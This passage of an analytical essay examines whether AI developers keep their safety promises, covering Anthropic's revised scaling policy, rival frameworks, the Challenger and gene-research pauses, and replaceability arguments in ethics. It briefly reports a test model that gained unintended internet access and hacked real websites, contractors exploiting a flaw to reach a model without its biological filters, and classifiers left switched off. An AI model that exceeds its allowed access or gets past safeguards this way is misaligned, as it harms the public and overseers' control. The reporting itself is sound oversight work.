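Under the 2025 wording, crossing a threshold like this required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it trained or deployed the model. Under the current policy, it has to carry out its own list of plans, one of which it had finished in October, ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the result, an automated system for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards), which the company judged at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. The promise to delay would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model or that every competitor close to one was careful. OpenAI and Google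 are close, so it probably has neither kind of evidence.

On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time.

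These steps are evidence that Anthropic is willing to hold back when no promise clearly requires it to. But the January condition is met when the company itself is satisfied, so nobody outside the company can say what result would lead to a longer delay.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

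OpenAI's approach handles uncertainty better than Appendix A. If OpenAI does not know how careful a rival is, its safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic has made no promise to delay in the same position. But it is easy to stay more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, so the main constraint is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

Google DeepMind's language is looser and attaches no conditions like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some protections do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted something similar. If two companies each promise to adopt a safeguard only when the other does, they may both adopt it or both go without, and either outcome is consistent with their promises.

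### The dispute over the change

In its defence, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, by then the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe is a separate factual question, and Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

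The company could have kept the old promise in name by filling in the blank safety levels with easy requirements. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits the company with candour. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. It thinks the Roadmap and Risk Reports improve transparency, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

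Critics who had taken the old policy as binding saw the change as a broken pledge. They had reason to take it that way, because in October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had defended such policies in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft of version 3.0, told Time he found the change understandable but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

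In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if any leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds that seem not to matter.

He is right, because a company will nearly always have an argument that this particular crossing does not matter, and a promise is a useful safeguard only if it restrains the company even then. Anthropic had always called the RSP a living document, and its board could always amend it, so the company did not strictly break a rule by changing the policy. But it had used the word "commitment", and it withdrew the commitment when models were approaching the thresholds where it would have constrained the company.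 GovAI is still right that the new text describes more accurately what Anthropic will do, but the new text also gives less reason to accept the risk.

### Safeguard or replacement argument?

The old promise had the form "if we see danger, we will hold back until we can contain it". In Appendix A it has become "if we see danger, and we are well ahead or our competitors are careful, we will hold back". When either added condition is true, the new promise is still a conditional safeguard and could prevent a catastrophe.

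When a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic justifies going on past the danger sign by arguing that stopping would not help. That is a replacement argument, and it needs evidence that the competitor would do at least as much harm if Anthropic stopped. Several companies now compete at the frontier, so Anthropic will probably be in this position most of the time. In practice, the RSP's promise to delay has therefore mostly become a replacement argument, although the steps Anthropic says it will take regardless of what others do are still ordinary safeguards.

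A promise that depends on rivals can still be useful. If every company promises to stop when the others do, and each can check the rest, they can all stop without any falling behind. Arms control treaties work like this. But the companies must be able to tell when the condition is met, and Anthropic has not said what evidence about a competitor would meet it.

The procedure for marginal risk is the best part of the new arrangement, because it requires Anthropic to admit when it is relying on other companies' behaviour. However, Anthropic defines the analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", while its argument for a race to the top claims that its example changes what competitors do. To the extent that this is true, the risks competitors pose are not unavoidable, and the Risk Report should also count how a pause by Anthropic would affect their behaviour.

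Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and he made no exception for what competitors might do. The RSP contains no promise that strong. Outside the situations in Appendix A, the company promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

### Signs of an empty promise

A promise to stop is empty if nothing that could realistically happen would make the company stop. Anthropic could show that its promise is not empty by stating in advance what it would count as clear evidence of a lead, or as a strong enough safety argument from a competitor. If it cannot describe such evidence, or if the evidence it describes would include secrets that no competitor would share, the first two commitments in Appendix A will never apply.

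Changes to the policy are another test. If a company loosens a threshold shortly before a model reaches it, or discovers afterwards that the threshold measured the wrong thing, the threshold never takes effect. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in July 2026 but still declared the threshold met in November, which counts in its favour. It would count against the company if the declaration led only to the research, record-keeping and reports it had already planned.

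The clearest evidence of whether Anthropic would keep its promise to stop would come from a time when it was plainly ahead. It could not then use careless competitors as an excuse, and its own rules would require it to wait until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained. If it trained or released the next model without that argument, it would have broken the promise when it was likely easiest to keep.

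## Have such promises been kept when they became costly?

AI companies have been promising to hold back for only a few years, and few of those promises have yet required much sacrifice. The record for older technologies is longer. In one of the best-documented cases, NASA found a dangerous fault in the space shuttle, imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight until a launch killed seven people.

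### The shuttle's launch constraint

Two solid-fuel rockets helped lift each shuttle. Each joint in the rockets had a pair of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had burned 0.053 inches into one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the rockets, responded to such findings by raising the amount of damage they called acceptable. Thiokol calculated that gas jets could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and showed in a laboratory test that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone.

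In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight in April. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and gas had started to burn the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the rockets at NASA's Marshall centre, then placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the flight in question.

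Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight. The senior officials who approved that launch told the Presidential Commission that they had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

He did have a reason. He thought the putty in front of the rings had hidden a faulty ring during the leak test, and that testing at a higher air pressure would expose any others. But the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings or leaks past them was 12% at the original test pressure and 88% at the highest.

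The joint that failed on *Challenger* was a different type, between two segments of the rocket, and Mulloy had put no constraint on it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why. He said the first ring in those joints had always sealed. She pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, it was suspect for the other.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was about 26°F. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and in a bench test at 50°F a ring had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. Mulloy objected to the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

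Earlier that day, NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds. That delayed the flight by a day, whereas taking the O-rings seriously could have grounded the fleet for months.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

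*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle that early was about 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate of the risk, and more than 1 in 5 by the engineers'. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had weakened too. At first, NASA required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the running time it wanted to approve. When turbine blades began to crack, it dropped the factor of two and approved running times as long as those of the earliest cracked blades. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

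### How the damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct, but changed her mind after going through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains that a launch constraint guaranteed an extra review but did not automatically stop a flight. A waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place, so Mulloy had followed the rules.

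Vaughan found the same sequence before launch after launch. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew, and its safe return became evidence for accepting similar or slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers had made these decisions together until the evening before the Challenger launch, and some of the engineers who opposed that launch had drawn up the earlier charts that justified flying.

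The organisation also made the danger hard to see. A day of argument among specialists was reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review. Damage that had once alarmed people came to seem routine because it happened so often.

Charles Perrow objects in *Normal Accidents* (1999) that this account leaves out who had the power to decide. The engineers pounded tables and raised their voices on the last evening, though he concedes that they presented their data badly, and their superiors told them to think like managers. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he writes. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), an essay on the memoir of Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch, adds a financial motive. NASA was thinking of hiring a second supplier and had put off signing a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol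 more than a billion dollars. When McDonald refused to sign the approval, his boss signed it.

Vaughan replies, in a passage quoted in the same essay, that even NASA's harshest critics, including McDonald, did not accuse any manager of knowingly risking lives to keep to the schedule. Her account explains the years before 1986 well, but it is weaker on the evening before the launch, when the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal and were overruled.

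Vaughan's version is more worrying for a promise to stop. Stricter discipline might have saved the crew if Mulloy had broken the rules, but if he followed them, an institution can carry out every step of its safety procedure and still fly with a fault it has formally declared serious. I am more critical of the procedure than she is, because Marshall's definition depended on whether the problem would occur again, while Mulloy told the commission that his reviews considered whether the damage was within past experience, a test that became easier to pass with each damaged ring.

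NASA repeated much the same process with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. After a piece struck *Columbia* in 2003 and led to the deaths of another crew, the programme's manager at first discounted foam as the cause, and Vaughan quotes him as saying, "We were comfortable with it."

### Pauses in biology

Biologists did better, at least at first. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. Another scientist telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg shelved the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of gene-splicing, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the hazards better.

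As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 around 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into rules for its grant-holders the following year.

The pause had lasted about seven months, and because everyone observed it, nobody fell behind a rival. But in early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing one at Harvard to clone the insulin gene broke the rules by using a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it that September.

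The US funding pause of October 2014 was stricter, because the government was paying for the work and could withhold the money. It covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The NIH at first halted 21 projects, then let 10 of them resume.

When the pause ended in December 2017, a review committee in the US health department replaced it. The committee was to weigh the risks and benefits of any project likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, but it saw only the projects that the funding agency sent it. By early 2023 it had reviewed three. It approved the first two, which continued Kawaoka and Fouchier's influenza research.

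Such a low number might mean that very little research was that risky. The case of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York that passed NIH money to a laboratory in Wuhan, suggests that the system also missed things. In 2016 the NIH allowed EcoHealth's experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses on the condition that the researchers stop and tell the NIH immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

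This safeguard was meant to take effect once a numerical limit was crossed. In a later experiment, mice infected with the hybrid viruses at first had far more virus in their lungs than mice infected with the original, and they became sicker. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away. EcoHealth disputed that the result had crossed the limit, and said it had described the experiment in a 2018 progress report to which no one at the NIH objected. If that is true, the NIH had the warning on file for three years before it told Congress. (The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.) In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

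On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader review policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. He paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful or contagious, until a new policy was ready. He also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Violators could lose access to federal life sciences grants for up to five years. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

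The White House was supposed to publish the new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025, and missed the deadline. The order had stronger penalties than anything before it, but without that policy, scientists did not know exactly which experiments the order covered or what would allow them to resume.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Nine more companies joined later.

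In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

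OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the files that anyone would need in order to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it describes.)

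A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Elsewhere the scoring was lenient. For example, Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because of its work with two charities, although the encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from investigators.

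The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. This fits the idea that companies keep the least burdensome promises first, but the study did not measure how burdensome each promise was, and it cannot show whether a company would have done the same things without promising.

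The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish an account of what they have done to meet each commitment. Anthropic keeps a page of this sort, last updated in July 2026.

### The missing filters

Anthropic's strongest example of a kept promise is its early activation of the ASL-3 safeguards. But in August 2026 it disclosed that some of these safeguards, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, from the safeguards' start in May 2025 until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too loosely to stop even the less capable attackers. Most of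 those with access could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the unfiltered conversations never reached the people responsible for finding misuse.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

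Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, though a careful attacker could have spread innocent-looking questions over many conversations, and an automated search might well have missed that. The company also concluded that other undetected problems like this one were now more likely, and it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

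Anthropic seems to have broken the promise unknowingly, and no deadline or competitor forced the mistake. Mowshowitz gives a second example in his commentary on the August report. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its past records.

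A change to one of Anthropic's thresholds is closer to the decision at NASA to count a turbine blade as failed only when it had broken in two. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts to meet it. There may be good scientific reasons for the new wording, but The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may already give significant help and do not meet the new threshold.

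### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold, because it judged the model so much better at hacking than earlier ones that general release would be dangerous. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's own search under the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

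Some people suspected a publicity stunt. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic therefore seems to have given up sales for a real reason, but only briefly. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

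A few contractors also got around the restriction by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

No published threshold required Anthropic to restrict the model, because its policy sets no formal threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz finds that omission odd, but he credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with good recent decisions about what to release. Anthropic used its judgement, as it did again with the delay it announced in November 2026. These decisions are welcome, but they are little evidence of whether Anthropic would obey a rule it had come to think was mistaken.

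### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cost of keeping the promise | Trigger | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle crosswind rule, 1986 | A day's delay | Clear | None needed | Kept |
| Shuttle launch constraint, 1985–86 | Possibly months without flights | Clear, but open to waiver | None; one manager imposed and waived it | Waived six times in a row |
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974–75 | Seven months, shared by all | Clear list of experiments | Pressure from other scientists | Kept |
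| Gene-splicing rules, 1977 | Perhaps losing a race | Clear | NIH, relying on laboratories to report | Broken, then the work redone |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Up to three years' work | Fairly clear | Government withheld money | Kept, with 10 of 21 projects exempted |
| EcoHealth's growth limit, from 2016 | Stopping an experiment | A number, though its application was disputed | NIH, relying on progress reports | Not reported promptly, according to the NIH |
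| White House commitments, from 2023 | Varied | Mostly vague | None | Average score of 53% |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, from 2025 | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Uncertain; Anthropic acted early | None | Adopted, with an eleven-month gap |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two months of wider sales | No formal trigger | None | Restricted, with a leak |

Nine cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a fair sample, because investigators spend years reconstructing a disaster, while a safety rule that works leaves little to write about. The cases suggest that whether an institution keeps its promise depends mostly on how much it stands to lose. Institutions kept their promises when doing so delayed them by days or months, especially if their rivals had to wait as well. They found exceptions when keeping a promise threatened a whole programme or their lead over rivals. Berg's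 decision to shelve his experiment in 1971 is a partial counterexample, since he acted alone and no rule required it, but he was one scientist giving up one experiment.

NASA and EcoHealth both had clear triggers, which helped less than one might expect. The clarity made it easier to hold them to account afterwards, which is useful after an O-ring failure but not after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to investigate.

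The 2014 pause is the only burdensome restriction here that held for years, and the institution enforcing it was not the one doing the research. Controlling the funding was not enough in the EcoHealth case, because the NIH relied on the grant-holder for information and apparently did not act on what it received. NASA's top officials likewise relied on Mulloy for information. An enforcer needs independent access to the evidence as well as the power to stop the work.

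The AI companies have not yet faced a comparable test. In the two cases of restraint above, Anthropic added protections or postponed sales and remained a leading developer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its new power to request an outside review of the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed the missing filters.

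## Does it excuse an act that someone else would have done it?

Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies when a careless competitor is close behind because, the reasoning goes, the competitor would go ahead anyway. Whether it would is a factual question. If it would, there is still the question of whether that excuses a harmful act. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1970s, and their best-known example is a chemist looking for work.

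### George and the keener rival

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate. He has poor health and small children, and cannot find a job. An older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder.

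A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would say that George should obviously accept, because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams objects that this ignores each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, rather than what others do. Opposition to chemical weapons is part of who George is, and a theory that requires him to set it aside whenever a more eager candidate would take the job leaves no room for integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* traces much of his work to this concern that moral theories can alienate people from their deepest values.

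Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that Williams thought Jim should probably accept. Jim would certainly save nineteen people, and the villagers are begging him to do it, whereas George would spend years on weapons research to slow it by an unknown amount.

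### Two different claims

George's colleague tells him both that his refusal would change nothing and that his rival for the job would do more harm. Strictly, these cannot both be true. If refusing would change nothing, George does no extra harm by accepting, but he does nothing to hold back the weapons either. If his rival would do more harm, accepting reduces the harm, which gives George a reason to take the job. People who use the replacement argument often start with one claim and end with the other.

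Jonathan Glover examined the first claim in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on the paper, Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference, but he thinks people believe far too easily that their own acts make no difference.

Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a plate of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits who each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but the whole village goes without lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, as much as if he had stolen one villager's whole lunch. The exception is a case with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where extra votes for a candidate who has already won change nothing.

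Catastrophic risk is usually more like the beans example. With 8.2 billion people alive, a company that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of human extinction causes an expected loss of 8.2 million lives, though it might call its contribution negligible.

Glover also saw that the principle is easy to abuse, because people who want to do something will persuade themselves that their doing it makes no difference. He discussed whether it might be better to keep the principle quiet. That would be hard now, but his worry about abuse applies to anyone whose job or company depends on whether the principle excuses them.

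### When acting lowers the risk

A little arithmetic shows what the second claim requires. Let H be the chance of catastrophe if an actor goes ahead, r the chance that a replacement steps in if it refuses, and H′ the chance of catastrophe if the replacement does the work. Going ahead carries a risk of H, and refusing carries a risk of rH′. The difference the actor makes is

H − rH′

and going ahead lowers the risk only if this is negative.

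Suppose that a laboratory's project has a 2% risk and a replacement's would have a 3% risk. The laboratory lowers the risk only if r is more than two thirds:

| Chance of a replacement | Risk if the laboratory refuses | Effect of going ahead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | −1.0 |
| 80% | 2.4% | −0.4 |
| 67% | 2% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5% | +0.5 |
| 20% | 0.6% | +1.4 |

The break-even value of r is H divided by H′, so the smaller the laboratory's safety advantage, the more certain it must be that someone else would replace it. If the laboratory's risk were 2.7%, it would have to be more than 90% sure of this.

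The formula also assumes that the laboratory keeps its rival out. If both build and their risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. The laboratory has then added 1.9 percentage points to the rival's 3%, even though it is the safer of the two. To allow for this, let s be the chance that the rival builds even though the laboratory has gone ahead. The difference becomes

H + sH′(1 − H) − rH′

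If the rival is certain to build when the laboratory stays out, the laboratory lowers the risk by taking part only if that cuts the rival's chance of building to less than about 34%.

George probably keeps his rival out, since the laboratory has only one vacancy. AI companies usually do not keep rivals out. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, and both companies now build some of the most capable models. A company therefore cannot use George's excuse unless it shows that it stops a rival from building, or that it makes rivals slower or more careful. Whether it does is a question for models of how races work.

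Even George's advantage may not last. In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, Duncan MacIntosh retells the story with George as an unskilled chemist who would set the project back years, so that even a pacifist could take the job in good conscience. But a laboratory that notices how little George achieves can replace him with the keener candidate. Similarly, a company that is much more careful than its rivals may lose the customers and investors it needs to keep competing if its care slows it down.

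### The case for taking the job

An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why it can matter that someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose someone can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that another person will certainly save J if he does not. He should save K's arm, since J will live either way. If benefits that would have happened anyway do not count in favor of an act, it is hard to see why harms that would have happened anyway should count against it.

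MacAskill applies this argument to careers. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company does no extra harm if her replacement would have caused the same emissions. If she gives most of her salary to charity, which her replacement would not, some people are better off and nobody is worse off. MacAskill says even the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take the job if they knew the facts.

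This reasoning suits extinction risk surprisingly well, because extinction kills everyone, whoever causes it. If a careful builder really does replace a careless one and lower the risk from 3% to 2%, everyone's chance of survival goes up. In many other cases, a substitute would have harmed different people, so the victims can complain that they would otherwise have been safe.

MacAskill defends some jobs that someone else would otherwise take, but not "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp, though those posts may be just as easy to fill. He also considers how strong the other moral objections are and whether the worker intends the harm. His best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. People admire Schindler because he did what another factory owner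 would not have done.

MacIntosh defends the weapons industry in a different way. In his parable, a sniper has wounded a soldier and keeps killing the comrades who try to rescue him. A psychopath in the platoon shoots the wounded man so that the rest can leave. MacIntosh argues that society sometimes needs people without scruples to do necessary work, and that this leaves everyone else with clean hands. He adds that good societies tend to be richer, so arms makers who sell to whoever can pay will usually help the better side.

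George's colleague treats the keen rival as a danger, whereas MacIntosh's argument gives society a reason to welcome him. MacIntosh's argument also depends on mistakes being reversible. He answers the example of a rich but evil regime by saying that better societies will eventually defeat it, though he concedes that "eventually" is hard to define. After a catastrophe that ended civilisation, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

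### What people do together

Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he made no difference, so if that were a complete excuse, neither would have done anything wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes no harm by itself.

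Parfit then describes two poisonings. In both, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first case, Y would have killed the man even if X had done nothing, and Parfit thinks both act wrongly. In the second, Y would not otherwise have touched the man, and kills him only because the man is about to die anyway and killing him saves someone else's life. Parfit thinks that Y is right to do this and that X is the real murderer.

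This suggests a useful test for AI companies, which is whether they would stop if their rivals did. A company that builds only because others are building, and makes the result less dangerous, is in a similar position to Y in the second case. A company that would build anyway is more like one of the gunmen, and each of its rivals can in turn use it as an excuse. Amodei and Altman have both supported a slower pace, but they also give cures and scientific discoveries as reasons to build, and those reasons would remain if every rival stopped.

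Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he holds that the gunmen act wrongly together but that neither acts wrongly individually, if "wrong" refers only to the actual effects of what each man did. Whether they deserve blame depends instead on what they intended and had reason to believe.

The draft also distinguishes situations in which holding back alone helps, does nothing or makes things worse. Suppose that two AI companies together create a 4.9% risk, and that the risk would disappear if both stopped. Judged by risk alone, what one of them should do depends on how the other would respond:

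| Rival's response if one company stops | Total risk | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | Falls to 3% | Stop |
| Hires the company's staff and takes over its work | Stays at 4.9% | Stop, if there is any chance that the rival will stop too |
| Drops its own precautions | Rises to 6% | Continue, and try to arrange for both to stop |

"I would do it more safely" is a good reason to continue only in the last row. Even there, continuing may not be enough. In his book, Parfit argues that someone who does the best he can alone still falls short if he could have persuaded the others to do something better together.

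### Complicity and lesser evils

A taxi driver who knowingly takes robbers to a bank cannot excuse himself by saying that another driver would have taken them. He has joined in the robbery, and many people think that is wrong in itself, whatever difference he made. But complicity can be worth accepting. A police informer who drives the robbers to get them to leave their guns behind has also taken part, and most people would forgive him.

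Integrity is a weaker objection when the actor is an institution, because a company has no conscience to protect in this sense, although its employees do. For individuals, integrity explains why George may refuse the job, but someone who has never opposed chemical weapons would not betray himself by accepting it. MacAskill also thinks that integrity can favour taking a distasteful job, as when Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he hated to support Karl Marx.

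The philosopher Stephen Gardiner raised a different problem in a 2010 essay on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some scientists argue that cutting emissions would be best, but that governments are failing to do it. They say researchers should therefore prepare geoengineering now, as the lesser evil, in case the world one day has to choose between it and catastrophic warming. Gardiner objects that this argument treats the failure to cut emissions like a natural disaster. He argues that the people who may face that choice, or leave it to their children, are largely the people causing it, and that they could still prevent it.

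When a company says it must build AI because its competitors will, it is describing an emergency it helps create, since its competitors are also reacting to it. This does not show that the company should stop alone, because building may still be the least bad choice left. But someone who helped create an emergency has a stronger duty than a bystander to help end it. A company that cites its competitors as its reason for building should therefore be working hard for an agreement that would remove that reason.

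### Working at an AI company

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its model Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith writes that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

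Carlsmith also does not believe that the medical and economic benefits of building superintelligence currently justify the risk. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about people alive today, since those people would gain from a delay of at least a few years. The only kind of justification he considers viable is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He adds that this can be a very bad argument too, for instance when a person just wants to be "part of the action".

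He gives separate answers for the company and for himself. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous behaviour in advanced models, share what it learns and support regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He acknowledges that this thought experiment could mislead, because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he is wary of stories in which the company does good but cripples its business.

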